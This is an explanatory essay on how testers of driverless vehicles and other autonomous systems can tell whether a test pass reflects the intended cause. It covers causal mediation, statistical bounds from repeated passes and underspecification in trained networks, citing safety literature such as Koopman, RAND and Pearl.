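# Legibility of autonomous system decisions: whether a test pass shows that the system succeeded for the right reason

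## What it means to pass a test for the right reason

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car or a military ground robot, that interprets its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Developers test these systems before release, and both developers and regulators treat a pass as evidence that the system will behave safely in use. A pass shows what the system did but not why. Legibility is how well testers can tell, from what they can observe, why a system acted as it did.

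*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) collects lessons and recurring mistakes from real safety arguments, mostly for driverless ground vehicles. It gives the plainest example. A pedestrian crosses in front of a driverless vehicle on a test track, and the vehicle doesn't hit her. Presumably its sensors detected her, its software classified her as a pedestrian, and its planner (the part that chooses the path for the next few seconds) braked or steered around her. But some planners generate paths at random, and a random planner may have happened to pick one that didn't cross hers. The vehicle may also have reacted to something unrelated, such as a shadow on the asphalt, and happened to take a safe path as a result.

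The same paper raises a fourth possibility, that the system has learned the test. If the pedestrian always steps off the same kerb at the same speed, and the developers have tuned the vehicle against that run for months, the vehicle may handle that run and little else. Koopman and colleagues compare this to a student who has memorised the answers. The usual remedy is to vary the test at random, but they warn that every relevant aspect of the problem has to vary. Changing the geometry of the crossing makes it harder for the planner to pass with a memorised path, but it probably does nothing about an object classifier that has over-fitted to the test pedestrian's appearance.

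In all four cases the test log reads the same: pedestrian crossed, no collision, pass.

### Where the question comes from

The phrase "pass the right tests for the right reason" goes back a year further, to Koopman and Wagner's *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (2018). They thought it unlikely that anyone could validate a driverless vehicle just by driving it on public roads, and they did not think that adding simulation and rare cases would by itself be enough for full deployment. Part of the problem is what they call implicit design. In a system that learns from examples, no engineer has written down what a pedestrian is, and the training data serve as both the requirement and the design. They suggested building in observability points, where testers can record and check an intermediate result such as a list of detected objects.

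Koopman and Wagner also wanted testers to separate several questions that a single test tends to mix together: whether the requirements are right, whether the model of the environment is good enough, whether the autonomy works correctly, whether it stays correct under disturbance, and whether the test scenarios are sufficient. This is useful because a pass in the pedestrian run might mean that the vehicle handles pedestrians correctly, or it might mean that the scenario was too easy to tell a good vehicle from a bad one.

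Defence testers reached a similar position in the same year. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) surveyed the field at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US Department of Defense. They concluded that good performance in a limited set of test scenarios will not, in general, validate a system's decision-making. One of the ten challenges they list is linking a system's overall performance to the particular behaviours that produced it, which they compare to working out which players on a football team are responsible for its wins. The comparison covers wins as well as losses, which matters because testers investigate the cause of a crash on the test track but usually move on to the next test after a pass.

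Some companies that test driving systems still face this problem. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries about how they test these systems. The practitioners' measures include collisions, scenario coverage, success and fault rates, accuracy, human interventions and passenger comfort, most of which describe outcomes. Problems with observability and uncertainty about when the evidence suffices were among the recurring issues that reduced their confidence in the evidence. An interviewee at a testing service provider said that preparing for a full-vehicle test can include fitting special equipment to access the vehicle's internal signals. The study can't establish how common any of this is across the industry, because it has only nine interviews, seven of them arranged through the researchers' own contacts.

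### Legibility to testers

The same vehicle can be much more legible to one group of testers than to another, depending on what data they have. A certification body that sees only the vehicle's position and speed has little evidence for choosing among the four explanations of the pedestrian test. The manufacturer, with a recording of the perception software's output, may be able to rule some of them out.

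Roboticists use "legible" differently. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines a motion as legible if a person watching it can infer the robot's goal. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still scores a path by how early an observer becomes confident of the true goal. A vehicle could slow down in a way that makes its intention to stop obvious to a pedestrian, while testers still cannot tell what made it slow.

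Testers and users may need different explanations of the same decision. Haugh and colleagues list four uses for an explanation: diagnosing a fault, predicting behaviour, finding the limits of dependable performance, and supporting the trust of the people who work with the machine. They expect different uses to need different explanations. A dashboard message reading "stopping for pedestrian" may reassure a passenger even if a shadow triggered the brakes. Testers need an explanation that is true of the run they just watched, and it may be far more detailed than any passenger would want.

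### Safety cases, oracles and opaque systems

Developers normally present a test pass as part of a safety case, which Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In the pedestrian example, the claim might be that the vehicle avoids people crossing city streets in daylight. The track run is evidence for that claim, but developers have to explain why a result on a track is relevant to streets. They usually do so by giving a cause, such as that the vehicle avoided the pedestrian because it detected her, and that it will detect people on streets too. The "right reason" is the cause assumed in the safety case, so "right" is relative to that argument and isn't a moral judgment.

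The definition depends heavily on the words "stated environment", which Koopman (2024) connected to Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard. Koopman asked whether the definition still works for vehicles whose surroundings change and can't be completely defined. Real roads have unexpected obstacles and unfamiliar types of vehicle. If developers can't list everything the vehicle will meet, they can't test it all, so the safety case has to rely more on the cause of each success.

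The rule or program that determines whether the pedestrian run was a pass is called the test oracle. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) built an oracle from the UK Highway Code. They translated driving rules into logical conditions, called assertions. At each time step, a database checks the relevant assertions against the recorded scene and returns a pass or a fail. In their worked example, overtaking, the program measures the distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle at the moment the overtaking vehicle starts to enter the adjacent lane, and checks whether that distance is safe. Other assertions have to hold throughout a run, or for some period before or after a chosen moment. An oracle for the pedestrian test could similarly require the vehicle to stay at least a set distance from the pedestrian while she is on the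 road.

All four explanations satisfy that oracle because it takes distances as input, and the distances are the same whether the vehicle detected her or got lucky. Harper and colleagues similarly observed that, for many of the rules, a checker may also need to monitor the vehicle's intent to show compliance.

A second difficulty with oracles is that the vehicle may legitimately brake hard, slow early or steer around the pedestrian. Testers therefore can't compare its behaviour with one correct answer, and a program has to judge which responses are acceptable. Koopman and colleagues conclude that the oracle itself becomes safety-critical. If the required gap between vehicle and pedestrian is too small, the program will pass dangerous vehicles.

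A system is opaque when testers cannot read its internal steps in terms that match the task. Haugh and colleagues write that in older software, the program's logic served as the explanation. A tester could trace the vehicle's braking to a condition about an object in the lane. Machine learning replaces those steps with a trained ability to turn inputs into outputs, which they liken to a hunch. The tester can still print out every number inside the network, but none is labelled "pedestrian", and the full printout is too complex for anyone to understand. Testers therefore lose the most direct way of choosing between the four explanations, and have to infer the cause from behaviour or build instruments that recover it.

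Non-deterministic behaviour means that the same system can act differently in the same situation from one run to the next. The vehicle with the random planner may pass to the left of the pedestrian in the morning and stop in front of her in the afternoon. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) requires objective criteria and reproducible results, and a planner that draws a fresh path each time makes results hard to reproduce. A vehicle can also pass a single run by chance. If three quarters of the paths the planner might draw across a wide track stay clear of the pedestrian, a vehicle with no working pedestrian detection will pass three runs in four.

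A brittle system can look random from the outside. Koopman and colleagues note that a perception system may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss her in another that looks almost identical to a human, and that slight haze or defocus can cause a miss. No random number is involved. The vehicle would do the same thing every time if the tester could reproduce the image exactly, but the tester can't do that on an outdoor track.

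An engineer with long experience of railway signalling argued, roughly, that randomness should be banned from safety-critical machines. In a comment on Koopman's blog, where part of the 2019 paper appeared, he compared the whole enterprise to making Russian roulette safe without taking out the bullet. He also gave the main reason the railway solution doesn't carry over easily to cars. A railway can control its own right of way and has a known safe state, while a car that stops in a snowstorm may leave its passengers to freeze.

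The ban would also remove only the lucky path from the list of explanations, leaving the other three in place. A fully deterministic vehicle that brakes for the shadow will do so on every run where the shadow is the same, so the testers get a reproducible pass that is no better as evidence of pedestrian detection.

### Why the reason matters

Testers care why the vehicle avoided the pedestrian on the track because they use the pass to predict what it will do in situations they did not test. The prediction holds only if whatever caused the success is also present in those situations.

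Suppose a vehicle that passed the track test is driving down a narrow street when a child walks out between two parked cars. If it avoided the test pedestrian by detecting her, there is at least some reason to expect it to detect the child. If its random planner got lucky, there is no such reason, because most of the paths that were clear on the wide track would now hit the child or the cars. If it braked for a shadow, it needs another shadow in the right place. If it learned the test, it relies on a kerb that this street doesn't have.

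A reasonable opposing argument, which Harper and colleagues give in general form, is that if a vehicle obeys every rule the law expects of a human driver, its behaviour is comparable to a human's and should be acceptable, or at least legal. On that view, the inner cause of the behaviour doesn't matter. We also license people after a short drive with an examiner, who can't observe what happens in their brains.

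A driving examiner can generalise from a short drive because she already knows a great deal about how people see and decide. If a candidate stops for a pedestrian, he has almost certainly stopped because he saw the pedestrian. We don't have that background knowledge about a trained network, so judging a vehicle by its behaviour alone requires tests that cover the situations it will meet. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ordinary driving on public roads does not effectively cover rare, complex incidents, so testers deliberately construct critical scenarios. These scenarios are still a small selection from an open-ended set. The less of the real environment the tests cover, the more the safety case depends on knowing why the vehicle passed.

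Even when testers know why a system passed, they may not know how far the result generalizes. Koopman and colleagues describe a simplistic avoidance test in which the pedestrian is a white man of average build in neutral summer clothing. If the recordings show beyond doubt that the vehicle braked because it detected him, the testers have still learned about only one kind of pedestrian in one kind of clothing. Koopman and colleagues call the result a minimum performance capability, well short of robust safety. "It detected a pedestrian" may be true of the run but too broad as a description of what the system responds to. Haugh and colleagues mention an image classifier that appeared to tell American from Russian military equipment but relied on whether the picture was brightly lit, a cue that researchers call a shortcut.

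Koopman and colleagues leave open whether the problem requires a full solution to explainable AI, which is research on making the reasons for learned systems' decisions understandable. They say that, at a minimum, a developer who plans to test with less real-world driving than is statistically necessary has to explain how the plan avoids these pitfalls, and will probably also have to show, for each type of test, that the vehicle passed because it operated safely and not by chance.

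## Writing down the reason the safety argument needs

To show that the vehicle avoided the pedestrian by operating safely, developers have to define safe operation before the run. After a pass, they can easily find a flattering explanation in the logs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that reasoning backward from a result to its likely cause relies on expert judgement and is prone to confirmation bias unless someone cross-checks it.

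Deciding early can also save testers from repeating tests. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, built a scoring program that reads saved logs of simulated drives, so testers can change the pass rule later without repeating the drives. This works only if the logs contain the data the new rule needs. If testers later decide that a pass should depend on where the vehicle expected the pedestrian to walk, but did not log that prediction, they have to run the test again.

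### The chain of claims

"The vehicle avoids pedestrians" is too coarse to check for causes. In a design that keeps perception, prediction and planning apart, it breaks into five claims about the run:

1. The sensors register the pedestrian.
2. The perception software reports an object at her position early enough to act on.
3. The software classifies that object as a pedestrian.
4. The software predicts that she will cross the vehicle's path.
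5. The planner changes the vehicle's speed or path because of that prediction.

Each claim needs a threshold. "Early enough", for example, depends on stopping distance. A vehicle travelling at 14 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop, and it covers another 7 metres if its software takes half a second to respond. To stop short of her, that vehicle needs the report when it is at least 21 metres away, so the second claim should use that distance as its threshold.

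Splitting a claim into smaller ones is standard in safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this decomposition, and requires the case to establish that any theory it relies on is appropriate and soundly applied. The theory here is that the five claims together explain the avoidance. A reviewer could object that a vehicle might detect the pedestrian, predict her path correctly and then brake for a shadow.

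With suitable recordings, testers can check the first four claims against the log. The fifth is a causal claim, and a log that shows a prediction followed by braking doesn't establish that the prediction caused the braking.

### What "because" means

The causal condition has two parts. With everything else held fixed, changing whether a pedestrian is in the path must change what the vehicle does. It must do so by changing whether the vehicle detects a pedestrian.

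The first part depends on the difference between observing something and setting it. Suppose logs from city driving show that the vehicle brakes more often when pedestrians are nearby. Pedestrians gather at junctions, where the vehicle slows for traffic lights anyway, so the pattern could appear even if the vehicle ignored pedestrians. Let X be 1 when a pedestrian is in the path and 0 when the path is empty, and let Y be 1 when the vehicle takes avoiding action and 0 when it carries on. Then P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the probability that the vehicle takes avoiding action when a pedestrian happens to be in the path, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability that it does so when testers put one there, regardless of the location or the traffic lights.

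The "do" is the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Setting X removes every arrow that points into X. The junction then no longer influences whether a pedestrian is present, so it can't create a misleading link between pedestrians and braking.

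The paper's worked example, which uses illustrative probabilities, shows how skipping this step can mislead an engineer. A camera system misses 5.5% of objects overall but only about 4.8% of brightly lit ones, as calculated from the paper's tables. Bright light mostly comes with sunny weather, which itself makes detection easier, so an engineer who relies on the correlation would wrongly expect brightening every image to help. Forcing the light to be bright in all weathers would raise the miss rate to about 5.9%. In the paper's model, a brightening step designed from the correlation raises the miss rate slightly, to 5.66%, while a shift towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

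The second part of the condition concerns mediation, in which a cause has its effect through something in between, called the mediator. Here the mediator is the detection record that the perception software passes on for prediction and planning. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, shows how to separate the effect that passes through a mediator from the effect that bypasses it.

Write D(1) for the detection record the software would produce with the pedestrian there, and D(0) for the record with the path empty. Write Y(x, d) for the vehicle's action when testers set her presence to x and the detection record to d, in an otherwise unchanged situation. Three differences then describe the run:

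- Total effect: Y(1, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0))
- Effect through the detection: Y(0, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0))
- Effect that bypasses the detection: Y(1, D(0)) − Y(0, D(0))

Testers measure the effect that passes through the detection, which Pearl calls the natural indirect effect, by leaving the road empty and giving the planner the record it would have received with the person there. They measure the effect that bypasses the detection, the natural direct effect, by putting the person on the road and giving the planner the empty-road record. If the vehicle avoided the person for the right reason, the total effect is 1, the indirect effect is 1 and the direct effect is 0.

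| What produced the pass | Total effect | Through detection | Bypassing detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detected her | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A random path happened to miss her | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The vehicle braked for a lamp post's shadow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The vehicle braked for her own shadow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The vehicle always brakes at that kerb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The classifier recognises only this test pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 0 |

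The second part of the condition is necessary because of cases like the pedestrian's own shadow. If testers remove her, they remove her shadow too, and the vehicle no longer brakes. From the total effect alone, they would conclude that the vehicle responds to pedestrians, but it would not brake for her on a cloudy day, when she casts no shadow. In the random path case, "everything else held fixed" has to include the planner's random numbers. They must be the same in both runs, or a difference due to chance will look like an effect of the pedestrian.

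As the last row shows, the condition doesn't rule out over-fitting. The vehicle meets it by braking on detecting her, even if it would detect nobody else.

The condition can also give the wrong answer when there are two sufficient causes. If a car ahead brakes just as the pedestrian steps out, the vehicle would have stopped even without her, so the total effect is 0 even if the vehicle detected her. Testers can avoid this by removing other reasons to brake from the scene.

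A harder case is a vehicle that brakes only when the detection record and a separate radar signal agree. It doesn't brake if it is fed the record on an empty road, or if the record is withheld when the pedestrian is present, so both partial effects are 0 while the total effect is 1. Pearl's example of a drug that works only alongside aspirin, given to a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, has the same structure. The developer of such a vehicle should name the agreement of the two signals as the mediator, which is a decision about the safety case that the formula doesn't settle.

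Pearl notes that researchers can rarely measure natural effects directly in people, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated under the same conditions. Software testers can make this kind of comparison in a repeatable simulation by restoring the same situation, including the random numbers, and changing one thing. On an outdoor track they can only approximate it.

### Outcome criteria and reason criteria

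In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a test checks a property P(x, y) that links an input x to a response y. An outcome criterion has this form, where x is the crossing, y is the vehicle's motion, and P might be "no collision, and a gap of at least one metre". Myers and Saigol's scoring rules also have this form, and the data they expect to need include speeds, distances between road users and time to collision.

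A reason criterion, P(x, z, y), adds the intermediate steps z, which are the detection, classification and prediction, with their times. Checking z in a single run shows whether these steps occurred in the right order. To show that they caused the action, we need the comparisons described above, so a full reason criterion applies to a set of runs.

The two criteria can disagree in either direction. The lucky planner passes on outcome but fails on reason, and a collision in Santa Monica, California, may be an example of the reverse. The Autopian's *A Self Driving Waymo Hit a Kid* reports that a driverless Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, and that the child had minor injuries. Waymo said its system detected the child immediately. If so, the first two links of the chain may have held in a run that any no-collision rule would fail. This is the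 company's own account, and early detection doesn't show that the later links worked. But a car that never detected the child would get the same fail under an outcome criterion, even though it would need different repairs.

An oracle for a reason criterion can compromise safety in more ways than one that measures distances. It relies partly on the vehicle's own records, so a wrong timestamp or a false "pedestrian" label can make a lucky pass look like evidence of detection. It can also reject good driving. Suppose the vehicle slows for a parked van because someone might step out from behind it, and is already crawling when a pedestrian appears. Myers and Saigol's criteria call for this kind of caution, since they require vehicles to allow for unreasonable behaviour by others. An oracle that requires "classified as pedestrian, then braked" would fail the run. Developers who tuned the vehicle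 to satisfy that oracle might make it wait for the label before slowing, which would make it more dangerous.

Redundant sensors create a similar problem. Gansch and colleagues model a vehicle that fuses the results of two sensors. The fused system misses an object 95% of the time when both sensors miss it, but 0.01% of the time when only one does. An oracle that requires a detection by the first sensor would reject almost every run in which the second sensor correctly took over. Testers who switched off the first sensor might also see no change and wrongly conclude that it contributes nothing.

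Gansch and colleagues measure a cause's effect along each path separately by letting it act along that path while holding it at a reference value on the others. In their example, the miss rate in heavy traffic is 9.6 times the rate in light traffic. It is 8.1 times as high when traffic acts only through the second sensor, and 1.2 times as high when traffic acts only by hiding objects from the first sensor. They built the example to resemble a real perception system but have not yet tried the method on data from one.

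The oracle can avoid most wrongful rejections by returning two verdicts: whether the response was safe, and whether the run supports the claim that detection caused the response. The vehicle that slowed for the van gets a yes on the first and a no on the second. It doesn't need repair, but the developer can't count the run as evidence of pedestrian detection.

### Causal arguments in safety cases

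Some safety cases don't need a reason criterion. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the arguments in them by how each connects evidence to a claim. In the pedestrian example, a demonstrative argument might be that the sensors, the planner and a backup brake each meet their requirements. A comparative argument might be that the vehicle hits no more pedestrians than its predecessor did, and a risk-based one that the estimated collision rate is below an agreed limit. A capability-oriented argument might rely on a speed limiter, and a normative one on compliance with a recognised standard.

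Causal or explanatory arguments link an observed safety outcome to the mechanism that produced it. Inferring detection on streets from detection on the track is an argument of this kind. The other kinds of argument sometimes don't require an explanation of why a particular run went well. For example, a comparison with the previous vehicle can be made without one if there is enough representative driving.

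The review's more detailed treatment mostly concerns failures. One of its two causal patterns covers fail-safe and fault-tolerance mechanisms. The other explains an observed failure by testing rival hypotheses, fixing the cause and checking the fix. Developers could apply this second pattern to a pass by testing whether it came from detection, luck, an irrelevant cue or a memorised test, although the pattern starts from an observed failure.

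Lee and colleagues also describe mechanistic evidence, which traces behaviour to a system's internal workings, as strong support for causal arguments. Their table lists six studies that explicitly use it, compared with about forty that use tests and other behavioural evidence. The imbalance is large, although the categories overlap and assigning studies to them involves judgement.

Developers can also make a separate safety case for one part of the chain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for a machine-learning component in a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

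### From the argument back to the instruments

*What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, Institute for Defense Analyses, 2019) describes how to plan tests by working backward from the argument they must support. Testers first ask what argument would convince the people who certify the system, then what evidence that argument needs, what measurements would supply the evidence, and what instruments could take those measurements. Tate adds that a large amount of evidence is not itself an argument, and that the wrong evidence doesn't help.

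Take the fourth claim, that the vehicle predicts she will cross:

- **Argument:** the vehicle slowed because it expected her to enter its path.
- **Evidence:** in each run, a crossing prediction came before the change of plan, and the plan stayed the same when testers withheld the prediction.
- **Measurement:** the time of the first crossing prediction, the time of the change of plan, and the pedestrian's true position at both moments.
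- **Instruments:** a recorder on the prediction software's output, a way to block that output, and a position tracker on the test dummy that is independent of the vehicle.

A team that started with the instruments already on the vehicle would probably have recorded its speed and position, and might not have noticed that the prediction data was missing until a reviewer asked for it.

Tate says testers can't assume that an autonomous system's behaviour varies smoothly between the conditions they try, so passes at two walking speeds don't guarantee a pass at a speed in between. He considers it difficult, if not impossible, to argue convincingly that perception and planning are dependable without evidence that they work as intended. This is an expert's judgement from a conference briefing, and he reports no experiment comparing cases with and without such evidence.

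### Whether designers can list the reasons in advance

One objection is that designers can't foresee every acceptable reason for avoiding a pedestrian. Lee and colleagues say that even listing every hazard is infeasible for AI systems, because developers discover new capabilities and risks during testing. Myers and Saigol reject the related idea of scoring each vehicle against a reference driving algorithm, partly because it could force every developer to imitate that algorithm.

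Learned systems can work in ways their designers might not have written down. Tate cites PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. An analysis of which pixels affected its steering found that the road surface had almost no effect and that the network relied on features that mark where the road isn't. An engineer asked to write down the reason in advance might well have written "it follows the road surface".

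A safety case needs to specify only the causes it relies on. If the developer argues that the vehicle will stop for people on streets because it detects them, the developer has to specify detection and test for it. The case can leave out any other ways the vehicle may have of avoiding people, as long as it doesn't rely on them. Similarly, PilotNet's developers could have claimed that it steers by the visible boundaries of the road, and testers would then have known to try roads with faint edges.

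This reply answers the objection about listing, but it means that little of the testing supports the case if most of the passes turn out to have come from causes the case doesn't mention. The developer can add a newly discovered cause, but should then test the revised claim on fresh runs, because the old results can't test a claim that was written to fit them.

The reply also assumes that the vehicle records detections. A network like PilotNet, which goes straight from images to commands, may have no identifiable internal detection of a pedestrian. Testers can measure how much her presence changes the commands in total, but they can't tell whether the change came from detecting her or from her shadow. The developer then has to build in an observability point, as Koopman and Wagner suggested, find the equivalent of a detection inside the network, or make a narrower claim.

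## What repeated passes prove when the system cannot be inspected

A tester who can't inspect the vehicle's software can still repeat the pedestrian test. If the vehicle avoids the pedestrian ten times out of ten, luck looks much less likely than it did after one run. The tester can calculate how much less likely, and which explanations the ten passes do not weaken.

### The bound from a run of passes

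Suppose the vehicle has a fixed probability p of failing any one run, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability of passing n runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long unbroken series of passes would be a surprise. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would make the series less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

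p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Passes with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Ten passes are compatible with a vehicle that hits the pedestrian in one run out of four. The random planner that avoids her three times in four would pass all ten runs about 5.6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for ruling it out. An eleventh pass would lower that chance to about 4.2%, which is enough to rule it out at that threshold.

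The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were above 26%, ten straight passes would happen less than one time in twenty. The probability that this vehicle's failure rate is below 26% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before they started.

On a test track, the assumption to worry about is that the runs are independent, because ten runs in one morning share the same sun, dummy and kerb. In a simulator, independence can fail completely. If the vehicle is deterministic and the tester restores exactly the same scene, every run repeats the first, so ten passes provide no more information than one.

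### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to road driving by treating each mile as a run. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless vehicles are no deadlier, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 vehicles about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

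The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent chance of a death. It treats the human rate as known and fixed, although Kalra and Paddock point out that it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Its constant failure rate also implies that nobody changes the vehicles significantly for 12.5 years. Finally, it assumes that nobody dies during those miles. If one person does, the same method needs about 435 million miles.

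The figure of 275 million miles was meant as a lower bound. If a developer's vehicles really are 20% safer than human drivers, they must drive more than 11 billion miles for the developer to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence. That would take the same fleet about 500 years.

The estimate in years depends on a fleet size that was generous in 2016. Three thousand vehicles would cover 275 million miles in about five months, but they would do so on public roads, so the evidence would arrive after the release it was supposed to justify. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it could be impossible to gauge the vehicles' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

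Counting miles without failure works much better for common events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would require 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which their fleet of 100 vehicles could drive in two months, or 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, which would take one month.

These limits were known before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of life-critical software without an impractically large amount of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Both were writing about software in general, including programs that engineers can read line by line. Reading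 a program gives the tester evidence beyond the test results, though it doesn't reduce the number of passes the formula requires. With an opaque system, the tester lacks that additional evidence.

### What repetition leaves tied

This example is invented, with numbers chosen only to show the mechanism. Before any test, a tester assigns weights to three explanations for a pass: 0.5 to the vehicle detecting the pedestrian, 0.3 to its reacting to an irrelevant cue, such as a lamp post's shadow, and 0.2 to luck. A vehicle that detects pedestrians passes 99% of runs. So does one that reacts to the cue, because the cue is present in every run. A lucky vehicle passes 60%.

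Bayes' rule tells her how to revise these weights. After each pass, she multiplies the weight of each explanation by the probability of a pass under that explanation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After ten passes, the unscaled weights are:

- Detection: 0.5 × 0.99^10 = 0.4522
- Cue: 0.3 × 0.99^10 = 0.2713
- Luck: 0.2 × 0.6^10 = 0.0012

Dividing each by their sum, 0.7247, gives the row for ten passes below.

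| Passes | Detection | Cue | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.543 | 0.326 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 0.612 | 0.367 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.374 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.000 |

The repeated passes have ruled out luck. The odds of detection against cue are still 5 to 3 after a hundred passes, as they were at the start, because each pass was equally likely under both explanations. Detection became more probable only because luck became less probable. A sceptical colleague who started with even odds between detection and cue would still have even odds.

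After ten passes, these weights give the vehicle about a 99% chance of passing the eleventh track run, up from 91% before testing. If the next pedestrian instead crosses a street that is as wide as the track but has no lamp post, and a vehicle relying on the shadow would hit the pedestrian there, the chance that the vehicle avoids the pedestrian is about 62%. It was also about 62% before testing, so the ten passes provide almost no evidence about how the vehicle will perform on the street.

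Repeating a test can distinguish two explanations if their pass rates differ, but it may take many runs. If the shadow were sometimes faint, so that the cue-driven vehicle passed 95% of runs, 61 passes in a row would move the ratio from 5 to 3 to about 20 to 1. A tester can distinguish the explanations far sooner by deliberately removing the shadow, as the next section explains.

If she could read the program, she might not need another run. If nothing in the code responded to the brightness of the road surface, she could drop the shadow from her list. Unlike a pass, that finding would be very probable under one explanation and very improbable under the other. With an opaque system, she can see only whether it passes or fails.

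Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a guide for military testers from the Institute for Defense Analyses, write that testers of a black-box system can't infer how it will behave in scenarios they haven't tried. They add that a manufacturer may understand how its software decides but keep it proprietary, and that this has already made several otherwise transparent systems black boxes to their testers. They want testers to have rights to the decision software and its data.

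Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when different values of it would produce the same observations. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to tests of whether a language model has the values its developers intended. Its formal account concludes that collecting more data under the same evaluation regime does not by itself resolve the problem. So the tester's hundredth pass under the same regime does not by itself show that the system succeeded for the right reason.

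Testers can often spot a tie of this kind before running a test. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026) proposes checking whether an evaluation could identify the quantity of interest at all before asking how precisely it would measure it. The evaluator lists the policies a model might be following and checks whether the planned questions would make them answer differently. In the paper's audit of a reasoning test, the basic questions alone could not distinguish the ideal policy from any of the alternatives that lacked the ability under study. With the full set of questions, all of those ties disappeared. Neither result required running a model. The tester on the track could do the same check on paper. If she plans ten identical crossings beside the same lamp post, she can see before booking the track that detection and shadow predict the same ten results.

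*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests that ask a model for the size of an object in an image. A model can locate the object, read the scale and convert pixels into physical units, or it can give a plausible size for that kind of object. If the test objects are of ordinary size, the score alone doesn't show which method the model used.

### Equal scores, different networks

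The two explanations in the constructed example are tied because the numbers were chosen that way, but real training can also produce ties. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. Nothing in the procedure favors the model that works for the intended reason, so which model the developer gets is partly arbitrary.

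In an image recognition experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies had the same design, data and settings, and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their scores on ordinary ImageNet test images were nearly identical, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

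The team then stress-tested all 50 copies on artificially damaged versions of the same images. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on clean images. A copy's score on clean images was a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones.

The evidence of underspecification is the spread in accuracy among copies that had the same training data and the same score on clean images. The fall in average accuracy isn't evidence of it, since a network may do badly on pixelated images simply because they differ from its training data. The spread also depended on the kind of damage, and on images with altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Even on the clean images, where the copies got about the same number right, they didn't always get the same ones right, and two copies gave different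 answers to 16% of the pictures on average.

For the pedestrian test, this means that a manufacturer could retrain its perception network, changing only the random seed, and get a network that passes the same ten runs but handles haze differently. The experiment shows that the ordinary test hadn't established what the network relied on, though it doesn't reveal what any single copy relied on.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a model designed to detect eye disease from retinal photographs. Ten versions, again identical except for randomness in the last stage of training, varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), but their statistical check indicated that sample size did not easily explain the difference.

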